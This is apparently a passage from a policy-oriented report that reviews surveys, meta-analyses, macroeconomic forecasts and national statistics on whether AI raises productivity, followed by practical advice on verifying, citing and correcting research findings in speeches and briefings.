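*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an NBER working paper, is a better source for the pessimistic view. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia on how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. Researchers at central banks, including the Bank of England, took part in the research, and a research council and two charitable or university funds paid for it.

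Yotzov and colleagues combine the two results in the abstract of their March revision, with "nine-in-ten reporting no impact on employment or productivity". The human-resources publication People Matters gives separate figures, with more than 90 percent reporting no effect on employment and 89 percent reporting none on productivity.

In the abstract of the February version, posted by Stanford, Yotzov and colleagues instead wrote that over 80 percent of firms reported no impact on "either employment or productivity". The two versions need not conflict, because if 90 percent report no effect on jobs and 89 percent report none on productivity, the share reporting no effect on either could be anywhere from 79 to 89 percent. The abstracts do not explain the change, so it might also reflect new data or different weights.

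The result was in the news again in August 2026. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article on layoffs first published by The Conversation, opened with it. Three days later, Futurism published Tangermann's *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (2026). Both headlines use a number for productivity that fits employment slightly better. Tangermann's summary has the right order, with more than 90 percent for employment and "almost as many" for productivity. The difference between 89 and 90 percent is too small to need correcting.

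More importantly, the headlines leave out that only 69 percent of the firms were using AI. AI is very unlikely to have changed productivity at the others. If all the firms reporting an effect used AI, they made up about 16 percent of users (11 ÷ 69). The survey was also at least five months old by August and asked about the previous three years, so most of that period came before the current models.

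Like the civil servants, the executives were estimating from memory. An executive can easily miss a gain of 1 percent when sales, prices and staffing change by more than that every year. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. If the past effect was as small as that, an executive whose firm had gained a little might reasonably have answered "no impact". The survey is good evidence against large gains at most firms by early 2026, but it cannot distinguish a small gain from none.

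Tangermann's headline also says that layoffs will continue. The survey gives limited support for that, because firms could reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years by not replacing people who leave. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

Official employment statistics look similar. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey in which 95.7 percent of businesses saw no change in employment from AI over six months, 2.3 percent saw an increase and 2.0 percent saw a decrease. The responses were collected from November 2025 to February 2026, when about 18 percent of businesses in the survey used AI, compared with 69 percent of the executives' firms. Any statement about "most firms" therefore depends heavily on which firms a survey reaches and what it counts as AI use.

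Such small percentages may also be unreliable. When the Census Bureau first asked, two years earlier, 5.4 percent of businesses reported that AI had changed their employment, although only about 5 percent were using it. These figures could both be accurate because the questions covered different periods, but some respondents may have guessed or misread the question.

### What company figures count

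Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), even though AI's effects are not yet clear in economy-wide data. Executives have a reason to present their AI spending as worthwhile, and they choose which numbers to give. AI developers have an additional reason to present AI favorably, because they sell it.

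In 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much code each of its engineers contributes. This measures activity, as pull requests did in the Copilot experiments, so it can rise without the company finishing more useful work.

Code per engineer also leaves out the cost of computing. Suppose an engineer's useful output doubles, but the company spends as much on AI for that engineer as on their salary. Output per hour has doubled, but output per dollar has not changed. A finance ministry interested in wages would want to know output per hour, while a department deciding whether to buy the same tools would need output per dollar.

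OpenAI has reported the share of research tasks that its agents complete. This comes closer to measuring useful work, because a task has an end and somebody can judge whether the result is acceptable. But it still doesn't measure a share of working time.

Suppose researchers give AI agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 40 correctly. That appears to save 120 of 300 hours. If someone has to spend half an hour checking each of the 100 results, checking takes 50 hours and the net saving is 70 hours, or 23 percent. If these tasks make up only a fifth of the researchers' work, the agents save less than 5 percent of their total time. The saving would be larger if software could check the results automatically, and smaller if the instructions took long to write.

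Changes in the completion rate can also be misleading. Researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, so the rate could fall while the agents become more useful. If researchers learn to avoid tasks the agents fail at, the rate could rise without any improvement in the model.

A policy writer can use both measures as evidence of how people work inside companies that build AI, and can track them over time if the definitions stay the same. The measures don't generalize to a tax office or a national economy, because few employers have staff who know the tools so well or such easy access to computing power. To turn either measure into a productivity figure, the company would also have to publish how much useful work it finished, how many hours and how much computing that took, and an estimate of what the same people would have done without AI.

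## Pooled estimates, national records and growth forecasts

A finance ministry needs a figure for a whole profession or a whole economy, which no single company's records can supply. Economists estimate it either through a meta-analysis or by multiplying the saving on a task by the share of the economy made up of such tasks. Any flaw in the original studies carries over into the result.

### Sixteen estimates for programmers

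In May 2026, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues pooled research on AI coding assistants in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. They found 10,115 records in four databases and included 23 studies with 27 effect sizes, 16 for productivity and 11 for learning. They excluded studies that relied on programmers' own impressions of their productivity. The 14 productivity studies include the toy-server trial, the Copilot experiments and METR's first developer trial.

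On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If output follows a bell curve, the average programmer with AI would do better than about 63 percent of those without it.

Maier and colleagues attribute 99 percent of the variation in the estimates to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.47 in the true effects. Since the mean effect is 0.33, AI would lower productivity in roughly a quarter of settings like these, and a company that expects the average gain could easily see a loss instead.

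Where a study took place made the most difference. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues conclude that experiments may overstate what employers can expect from everyday work. They are probably right, but the units exaggerate the contrast. Each effect is a gain divided by the standard deviation, so the same gain looks smaller where people's output varies more. The invented trial's saving of 6 minutes a letter is an effect of 0.6 if the standard deviation of clerks' times is 10 minutes, but 0.2 if it is 30 minutes. Open-source projects vary widely in size and activity, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion gives conservative figures for some of these studies.

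They also added the studies one at a time in order of publication year and found that the average barely changed between 2022 and 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. However, two of the open-source studies, published in 2024 and 2025, examined versions of Copilot built on GPT-3. The search ended in December 2025, so the result provides little evidence about the agents programmers use now.

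Two tests for publication bias gave different results. Egger's test checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with weak results went unpublished. The small studies did report larger effects (p < 0.001). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies with weak results are missing, found none. Maier and colleagues think the pattern in Egger's test may reflect real differences between settings. That is plausible, because the small studies were mostly laboratory experiments, where effects were largest. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when studies vary this much, so publication bias remains possible.

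The learning results contrast with the retracted meta-analysis on ChatGPT in education. Students who had learned programming with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher if they could use it in the exam. Without it, they scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

### Does the quality of the studies matter?

Two raters assessed each estimate using standard checklists, one for randomised studies and one for the rest. The checklists cover matters such as whether random assignment worked, how much data is missing and whether the researchers reported their results selectively. A high rating means bias could easily have affected the estimate, but doesn't show that it did.

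The raters judged 16 of the 27 effect sizes for productivity and learning (59.3 percent) to be at higher risk of bias. For productivity alone, the figure was 10 of 16. Common problems were a lack of preregistration and, in studies where the same people worked with and without AI, a failure to account for what they had learned the first time.

Maier and colleagues then tested whether the rating predicted the size of the effect. For productivity the p-value was 0.089, above the usual threshold, and they concluded that "the findings are robust regardless of study quality". That conclusion does not follow from a non-significant result. The higher-risk estimates averaged 0.50 and the lower-risk ones 0.08, a gap of 0.42, which is larger than the pooled effect. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −0.06 to 0.90, so the data are consistent both with no difference and with weak studies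 exaggerating the benefit by nearly a standard deviation.

The test had little power because there were so few estimates. If the true gap were 0.42, the test would fail to reach significance about six times in ten. The six lower-risk estimates have an interval from −0.29 to 0.45, so on their own they would not support a headline that AI makes programmers more productive, but they do not rule out a fair-sized gain.

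Study quality is also correlated with setting. All seven laboratory estimates received a high-risk rating, and all six lower-risk estimates came from companies or open-source projects. Laboratory effects may be larger because short, well-defined tasks suit AI, or because the experiments were weaker. The sixteen estimates can't separate these explanations because they include no lower-risk laboratory results. Several well-run laboratory experiments would help more than another meta-analysis of the same papers.

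### People with AI, compared with AI alone

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, compares people and AI working together with whichever of the two does better alone. Across 54 experiments, the combination did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. Removing eight outliers reduced the deficit to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

This is compatible with a positive effect for programmers, because the comparison is different. A person can do much better with AI than without it and still do worse than the model would have done alone, as Merali's participants did when they edited strong models' drafts. An employer deciding whether to give staff a tool needs the comparison with unaided staff. *AutoAnalysis* is more relevant to whether a person should be involved in a task at all, and "AI lowers performance" would be a poor summary of it.

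### Scaling up a task

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contains the best-known cautious forecast. The forecast doesn't depend on the materials-science paper, which Acemoglu praised and later disavowed.

He uses Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of one activity raises total factor productivity by roughly that activity's share of the economy times the proportional saving. Total factor productivity is the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. If writing letters made up 2 percent of the economy and AI cut its cost by 10 percent, total factor productivity would rise by 0.2 percent.

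For AI the calculation has four factors, which *AI Economics* (2026) sets out:

gain ≈ share of tasks AI could do × share of those worth doing with AI × labour's share of costs × saving in labour costs

With Acemoglu's numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

The first number, 19.9 percent, comes from a 2023 study that rated which tasks language models could speed up, and is weighted here by wages. The second, 23 percent, is the share of such tasks that would be profitable to automate within a decade. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), so applying it to writing or programming is a considerable extrapolation. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy that AI affects, about 4.6 percent.

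The last number is where the experiments come in. *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*, a newspaper version of the argument, names Noy and Zhang's writing experiment among its sources. The other is the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. The first found a 40 percent saving in time and the second 14 percent more problems resolved per hour, and the average of 40 and 14 is 27. So a forecast for the whole American economy takes its saving from 453 people writing short pieces online and one company's support agents. (An increase of 14 percent per hour is a saving of only 12 percent in time, but correcting for that would hardly change the answer.)

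The table shows what happens if the saving changes and everything else stays the same.

| Saving in labour costs | Where it comes from | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Customer support only | 0.34% |
| 27% | Acemoglu's average | 0.66% |
| 40% | Writing experiment only | 0.98% |
| 56% | Toy-server trial | 1.37% |

Even the experimental result most favorable to AI implies productivity gains of less than 0.14 percent a year. People argue a great deal about the experiments, but the share of tasks worth doing with AI has more influence on the estimate. If that share were 50 percent instead of 23, Acemoglu's own figure for savings would give a gain of 1.4 percent over the decade, and at 100 percent it would give 2.9. The 23 percent figure comes from computer vision, and falling prices and better models have probably made it too low.

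The savings in the table don't account for time spent checking the AI's work. Reducing Acemoglu's 27 percent saving by a third to allow for corrections, as in the invented trial, would lower his forecast to 0.44 percent. He makes a different downward adjustment, arguing that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge, and that AI will help less with harder ones.

The forecast also changed between versions. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the April 2024 draft, which put the gain at 0.71 percent, or less than 0.55 percent after adjusting for harder tasks. The blog warned that 0.71 percent was the total for ten years, about 0.07 percent a year, and added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate. Leaving out "over ten years" can make the forecast look ten times as large.

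A more basic objection is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing tasks people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the most important effects are outside this category, especially in research, where even mild changes in how scientists work could double productivity growth. The criticism is serious because a one-off saving raises the level of output, while faster discovery raises its growth rate for as long as the faster pace lasts. Without the materials-science paper, a forecaster who wants to include faster research has to choose a number based on much weaker evidence.

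### Why Goldman Sachs and the OECD got larger numbers

In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. They reviewed the tasks in hundreds of occupations and judged that AI could eventually automate about a quarter of all work. They then assumed that most exposed workers would keep their jobs and become more productive, and that the rest would lose their jobs but add to output in new ones.

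Over ten years, 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16 percent. Acemoglu's formula gives only 3.6 percent, even with his 4.6 percent share of tasks replaced by Goldman's quarter. The larger share of tasks explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from bigger gains per worker, the output of people who change jobs, and the choice of measure. Labour productivity, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker. The starting dates differ too. Goldman's decade begins once companies have widely adopted AI, and nobody can say when that will be, so a slow start would not prove the forecast wrong.

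In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a working paper with an estimate in between: AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Its economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, began much as Acemoglu did, with experimental savings of around 30 percent. But they counted more tasks as exposed to AI and considered faster adoption, with 23 percent of the economy using AI after ten years in the slow case and 40 percent in the fast one.

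They then modeled how industries trade with each other, which can raise or lower the total. Cheaper software lowers costs for the banks and hospitals that buy it, which spreads the gain. But an industry whose prices fall may shrink as a share of spending, leaving more of the economy in work that AI barely affects, such as construction or personal care.

All three forecasts use much the same experimental evidence. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI will reach, how fast companies will adopt it, and what displaced workers will do next, so better experiments would not settle the disagreement. When a speech quotes one of these forecasts as "research on AI and productivity", the figure depends mostly on those assumptions.

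### Danish payrolls

National records let researchers look for effects instead of assuming them. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed likely to benefit from chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, users in 2024 reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their work hours, and the effects varied considerably with how much employers encouraged chatbot use. That is about an hour in a 37-hour week, and less than half of what British civil servants reported for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

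Two years after ChatGPT's release, the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above about 1 percent.

This is strong evidence on pay and working time, but people often cite it as though it were equally strong on productivity. An employee who finishes a task an hour early doesn't automatically earn more, and in a salaried job the recorded hours rarely change. Payroll data would look the same whether the employer kept the whole benefit as extra output or the workers took it as longer breaks.

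The reported saving is also small enough to be consistent with the cautious forecasts. If a fifth of a country's workers saved 2.8 percent of their time and used all of it productively, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of about 0.3 percent, which would be hard to detect in any national statistic.

### American productivity since 2022

Recent quarterly productivity figures for the United States have been strong. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which summarises the official release of 5 November. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual rise during the quarter was about 0.9 percent. Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the title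 of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures are official, and a writer who wants to show an AI boom will be tempted to cite the 3.6 percent.

The 3.6 percent productivity figure predates a revision to the official estimate of economic growth. On 25 November the government raised its third-quarter estimate by 0.9 percentage points, to 4.3 percent, according to Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*, on the blog Econbrowser.

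Productivity growth has also risen over the longer term, from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Luck thinks most of the increase has nothing to do with AI. In his account, many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have been letting the surplus go since. Output per hour rises when a company does the same work with fewer people, even if it has bought no new technology.

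He offers several kinds of evidence. Hours grew much more slowly than before the pandemic, while output grew at about the same pace as before. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up to about 5 percent a year. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut back the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, rose only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

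The industry comparison is the most direct test, but its productivity data stop in 2024, when few companies used AI heavily. It is good evidence that AI did not start the acceleration, but it provides little evidence about 2026. Luck's explanation also has a weakness, since companies should eventually run out of surplus workers, yet the fast growth has gone on for years. The third quarter of 2026, when output also grew quickly, looks more like the late 1990s. One quarter is very little evidence, though, and spending on data centres would raise output even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive.

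In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

### The case that the gains are on their way

Carollo and colleagues nonetheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They point out that most firms use it lightly or not at all, that the models keep improving, and that AI already seems to be speeding up research, for example on proteins and AI itself.

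Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, makes the optimistic case in an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He says most companies have not adopted AI in any serious way, some have put many people to work on it without results yet, and perhaps one in ten has worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

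Productivity might fall before it rises when firms adopt AI, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Suppose an office of 100 clerks assigns four of them to redesign its work around AI. For a year it pays for the same hours but sends 4 percent fewer letters, so its measured productivity drops by 4 percent, even though the four are building something valuable. National statistics count their hours but mostly leave out the value of the new way of working, because nobody sells it. If the redesign then lets the office send 10 percent more letters than it originally did, the statistics record the whole gain in later years, after the hours spent creating it have already been counted.

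Early computers are the usual precedent for the J-curve, since offices had them for years before national productivity improved. CSIS replies that hours worked were still rising then, whereas growth in hours has now collapsed. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute the J-curve, which concerns what happens inside firms. The bigger problem is that the early stage of a J-curve looks the same as a technology that doesn't work. To tell them apart, economists would need to see early adopters pull ahead of similar companies that waited.

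Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity since the end of 2019. At the 2.1 percent a year he calculates for that period, productivity has risen by about 14 percent, so AI would account for less than 4 percent of the rise. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, whom 冯 also interviewed, finds no AI effect in total factor productivity for 2024 and 2025, and a decline in 2026. Half a point spread over six years would be easy to miss in such data, so the two economists differ less about the past than in their forecasts.

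### A tenth of a point in the federal budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget forecasts for the US Congress, added an AI adjustment to its main ten-year forecast in February 2026, while the argument was still unresolved. According to CSIS, this was the first time it had done so. The CBO had finalised the forecast's economic assumptions on 3 December 2025, and its shorter January report, CBO (2026), already listed generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Neither that report nor the CBO's summary of the February outlook gives a figure for the effect.

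The CBO's adjustment for AI, about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, reached the public mainly through the press. Fortune (2026) reported that output in 2036 would be 1 percent higher than without AI, which is the adjustment added up over ten years. Lawder and Cowan, writing for Reuters, called the boost nominal and contrasted the CBO's outlook with the Trump administration's predictions of 3 to 4 percent growth in 2026. The adjustment is close to Acemoglu's forecast and far below Goldman's.

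No one will be able to check such a small adjustment for a long time, because November's revision to a single quarter's growth was nine times as large. If productivity grows quickly over the next two years, supporters of the forecast will say that AI arrived early, and if it grows slowly, they can point to the J-curve.

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, though he added, "I don't think anybody can know". He also warned against counting on faster growth to improve the budget. He said AI would improve it if the government did nothing for people whose work AI disrupted, but he neither expected nor recommended that the government do nothing.

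CSIS estimates that the federal government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the whole labour-driven part of the productivity speed-up since the pandemic were lost. By a CBO rule of thumb that CSIS also quotes, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion, which is roughly the amount that depends on the CBO's AI adjustment. Because CSIS gives the $2.2 trillion figure soon after describing that adjustment, a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the full amount depends on AI.

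## How to check, cite and correct a finding

Someone drafting a speech or briefing can catch most of these mistakes before publication. They can do the first checks alone in minutes, but the later ones depend on a reply from an author, an employer or a specialist.

### Find the study and record its version

Before citing a number, the drafter should open the original paper, even if a respected official has already quoted it. The paper should show who took part, which tool they used, and whether the number measures the effect of having access to the tool or of using it. If the number isn't in the paper, the drafter should not repeat it.

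The next step is to write down the version and its date. arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* explains how to include the version number in a citation. The arXiv record shows that Toner-Rodgers submitted version 1 of the materials-science paper on 21 December 2024 and that version 2, dated 20 May 2025, is the withdrawal. A footnote citing "version 1" would have prompted later readers to look for a version 2.

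Sound studies change too, as the consulting experiment did between its working paper and the published article. Anyone who reuses a paragraph from an old briefing therefore needs to know which version of the study it cites.

### Check its status

The Retraction Watch Database is the obvious place to start checking a journal article. Crossref keeps the full file in a public repository, which is linked from Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Jamieson (2025), in *Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It*, counted 38,991 entries for the ten years to June 2025, comprising retractions, expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. A working paper that no journal published doesn't fit any of these categories.

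The table shows what a drafter would have found by looking up the materials-science paper.

| Where to look | Before 16 May 2025 | From 20 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Database of journal retractions | No warning | Probably no warning |
| The paper's page on arXiv | No warning | "Withdrawn by arXiv Admin" |
| A PDF saved earlier | No warning | No warning |
| IDEAS, an index of economics research | No warning | "Revised May 2025" |
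| MIT's economics department | No warning | Statement of no confidence |

The IDEAS entry for Toner-Rodgers's paper is the most misleading. Its suggested citation lists the withdrawal as a revision, and the page still shows the full abstract. An economist who checked only that page might have thought Toner-Rodgers had improved the paper.

bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, handles withdrawals better. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the server stamps "Withdrawn" on the PDFs of all earlier versions and, since August 2023, has put the word at the start of the title that it sends to search engines and indexes. Under the policy in *Withdrawing an article*, arXiv puts a banner on the earlier versions' web pages. If arXiv also changed the title, an index that copies its records would probably pick up the warning automatically.

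Checking the paper's status before 16 May 2025 would not have revealed a problem, because MIT was still reviewing the paper in confidence. For the next four days, a drafter could have learned of the problem from MIT's statement or the news, but not from arXiv. The best quick check is therefore a web search for a paper's title with the words "retracted", "withdrawn" and "concerns", at the start of drafting and again on the day of publication.

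References also need a final check after the last edits. In November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, postponed a report on correcting the scientific record because some of its citations gave authors the wrong first names. Staff had added references during revisions, after the main citation check, and nobody had verified them, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). The papers were real and relevant, so the errors did little harm, but a withdrawn study could have been added unnoticed in the same way.

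### Ask where the data came from

In a blog post on 26 December, *data showing AI productivity gains in materials science*, Mulvany (2024) thought the preprint looked rigorous but wanted to know more about which laboratory it had studied. Asking this required no special expertise, and Mulvany did so ten days before Elkan's email.

An author who has promised a company anonymity can still answer several questions:

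- Who else has worked with the raw records?
- Has anyone besides the author spoken to the company?
- Which ethics board approved the study, and will it confirm this?
- Would the author name the company to someone else in confidence?

An honest student working alone might have to answer "nobody" to the first two questions. That answer wouldn't be evidence of fraud, but an official should not base a conclusion on data that only one person has seen.

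Paperwork is weaker evidence than a conversation with the company, because a dishonest author can forge an agreement or set up a lookalike web address. Whoever contacts the company should look up its phone number or email address instead of using one supplied by the author. A speechwriter who doesn't know the company's name can't do this, but the author's adviser usually can. In this case, a speechwriter could have asked Acemoglu or Autor whether they had spoken to anyone at the laboratory.

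### Do the arithmetic and ask someone in the industry

A reader can divide a few estimates by their standard errors, as in the check of the significance stars, in about ten minutes. Converting percentages into quantities also helps. The paper described 1,018 scientists who each discovered about one new material every two years, or roughly 509 a year for the whole laboratory. A 44 percent rise would bring that to about 733.

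An economist may not know whether one company could plausibly add 733 materials a year to its list of compounds fit for products. Someone who has worked in industrial research could judge that, and might also know which companies are big enough to do it.

The drafter may need to ask more than one person. The physicist who wrote *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* after MIT's announcement works on computational materials science, and began by admitting to knowing little about research companies or economics. Such a specialist could judge the crystal calculations, but perhaps not whether the company existed. That took someone with Elkan's experience of industry.

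It is better to ask these experts whether and where the work could have happened as described than to ask whether the paper is good, because a busy expert might judge the paper from its abstract.

### Test the conclusion without the study

The drafter can delete the study, along with every sentence that relies on it, and reread the conclusion. If the conclusion still follows from the remaining sources, the study was only an illustration. If the remaining sources support the conclusion for fewer people or kinds of work, the draft should say so. If they don't support it at all, the drafter needs better evidence or a different conclusion.

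The test matters most when there are few studies. Suppose three studies find gains of 44, 10 and 6 percent, an average of 20. Without the first, the average is 8. If thirty studies averaged 20 percent and one of them had found 44, removing it would lower the average only to

(30 × 20 − 44) ÷ 29 ≈ 19.2 percent.

Speeches usually cite only a few studies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in the briefing that Markson reported on that "single studies can become powerfully relied on" when AI spreads faster than evidence about it.

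The drafter should remove all evidence that comes from the same data or research team together. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, looked at 27 retracted medical trials from one research group and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used them as evidence. They judged that 45 of the 88 would probably reach different findings without the trials, and that the change would be substantial in 39. This effect is much larger than the one found in the earlier study of meta-analyses. One reason may be that a single group had supplied several of the trials in the same review. In the debate on AI and productivity, a newspaper story, a podcast and a speech based on the same paper should be removed together.

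Forecasts also need to be tested by leaving out one study at a time. A writer who quotes Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 percent could add that it becomes 0.34 or 0.98 percent, depending on which of his two experiments is left out.

### Write the citation

A reader needs six facts to judge a finding. Noy and Zhang's writing experiment supplies all of them.

| Fact | Noy and Zhang |
|---|---|
| Population | 453 college-educated professionals on a website for paid studies |
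| Tool and date | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, January and February 2023 |
| Design | Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for a short writing task |
| Outcome | Minutes taken |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 11 minutes less than the 27 that others took (95 percent interval 8 to 14) |
| Publication status | *Science*, July 2023, with public data |

In a briefing, this becomes:

> In an online experiment with 453 professionals in early 2023, those randomly given access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) finished a short writing task 11 minutes faster on average (95 percent interval 8 to 14 minutes) than the others, who took 27 minutes (Noy and Zhang, *Science*, 2023).

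Now suppose a speechwriter has the sentence "AI makes consultants' work 40 percent better." The experiment behind it is sound, but the sentence gives an outdated number and leaves out everything else. In full, it could read:

In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to plan a new shoe and its launch with or without GPT-4 (April 2023 version). Plans made without it averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, and access to GPT-4 alone raised the score by 1.3 points (95 percent interval about 1.2 to 1.4). On a second task, chosen because GPT-4 got it wrong, consultants with AI did worse. *Organization Science* published the study in 2026.

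A minister's speech can say that consultants using a 2023 AI model planned a product launch better than those without it, but gave worse advice on a problem chosen to be too hard for the model. A footnote can supply the remaining details.

Sometimes a sentence needs the size of the effect added. The Congressional Research Service gave the companies, tool, dates and take-up of the GitHub Copilot experiments, but wrote that developers with early access "completed more coding tasks and completed them more successfully" without saying how many more. Adding the 2025 paper's estimate of the effect of access (4.7 percent, with an interval from about −2 to 12) would have shown an aide how uncertain the gain was. The claim about success also needed a qualification, given the failed builds at Accenture.

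### Correct the document after publication

In its standard for marking retracted research, NISO recommends that publishers add "RETRACTED:" to the article's title. The colon distinguishes a retracted paper from one whose title uses the word in another sense. Publishers should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page, and link the article and the retraction notice to each other. The notice should be free to read.

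NISO also asks publishers to consider telling preprint servers, funders and the authors' institutions, and, where feasible, those responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis. It does not mention people who write speeches or government briefings. The practice is voluntary and deals with preprints mainly as items related to a journal article, so it did not require anyone to tell the ECB about the materials-science paper.

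Governments and central banks could still copy the parts that suit them. A correction should have a date, identify the passage, explain what happened and say whether the conclusion still holds. The Congressional Research Service's note does the first three. For Lagarde's speech, a note could read:

> This note was added on 2 June 2025, and the text above is unchanged. MIT has said it has no confidence in the data behind the study in footnote 15. The speech therefore now has no reliable source for its claim about scientific research, and less support for its conclusion about inequality.

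A publisher can revise a briefing, unlike a speech. The publisher should keep the old version available, with a link to the new one, so that anyone who quoted it can find out what changed. It should also send the correction note to any organisation that reposted the document.

Reviews of research can include corrections in regular updates. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) pool experiments on generative AI and learning mathematics in *LLAMA LIMA*, and publish a new version every two months. In the sixth version, of November 2026, they added five studies, removed two, and reported that the average effect had fallen from 0.57 to 0.52 standard deviations. They also changed some statistical assumptions, so the removals may not account for the whole fall. They list these changes at the front and ask readers to cite the version number.

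The team also has a rule for suspicious studies. If a paper cites references that don't exist or reports implausible data, every member examines it. If doubts remain, the team writes to the paper's authors and excludes the study if nobody replies. The team will reconsider it if the authors later send more information. This lets the team act on doubts without waiting for a journal to retract the paper or accusing anyone of misconduct.

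Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning had no such process. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis showing substantial publication bias, yet the original stayed unchanged for almost a year. A regularly updated review can still be wrong, and its team may stop updating it, so a drafter should check the date of its last search. The evidence on productivity that officials cited in 2025 included no regularly updated review.

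### Do notices and alerts work?

Alerting researchers that they have cited a retracted article seems to do little to reduce new citations to it. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report a randomised trial with nearly 16,000 retracted articles. For half of the articles, they emailed researchers who had cited them, sending 246,749 messages in early 2024. Over the following year, these articles received new citations at almost the same rate as the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

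Of the 15,667 researchers who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6 percent had been unaware of all the retractions it listed. Only about 6 percent of the emails got an answer, so that share may not hold for everyone. The trial was also limited because it emailed people who had already cited a paper, and many new citations presumably come from people who haven't. DeVito and colleagues suggest that warnings in reference-management software may already be having an effect. Writers see those warnings while compiling their references, when changing one is still easy.

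Getting people to correct published work is harder. Avenell and colleagues emailed authors, and sometimes editors, about 86 reviews and guidelines that relied on the retracted trials. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40 to 62 percent but did not lead to more corrections. A year later, only nine of the publications had a correction. Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark such publications until their authors have dealt with the problem. A central bank could mark a speech in the same way while its staff decide whether the argument still holds.

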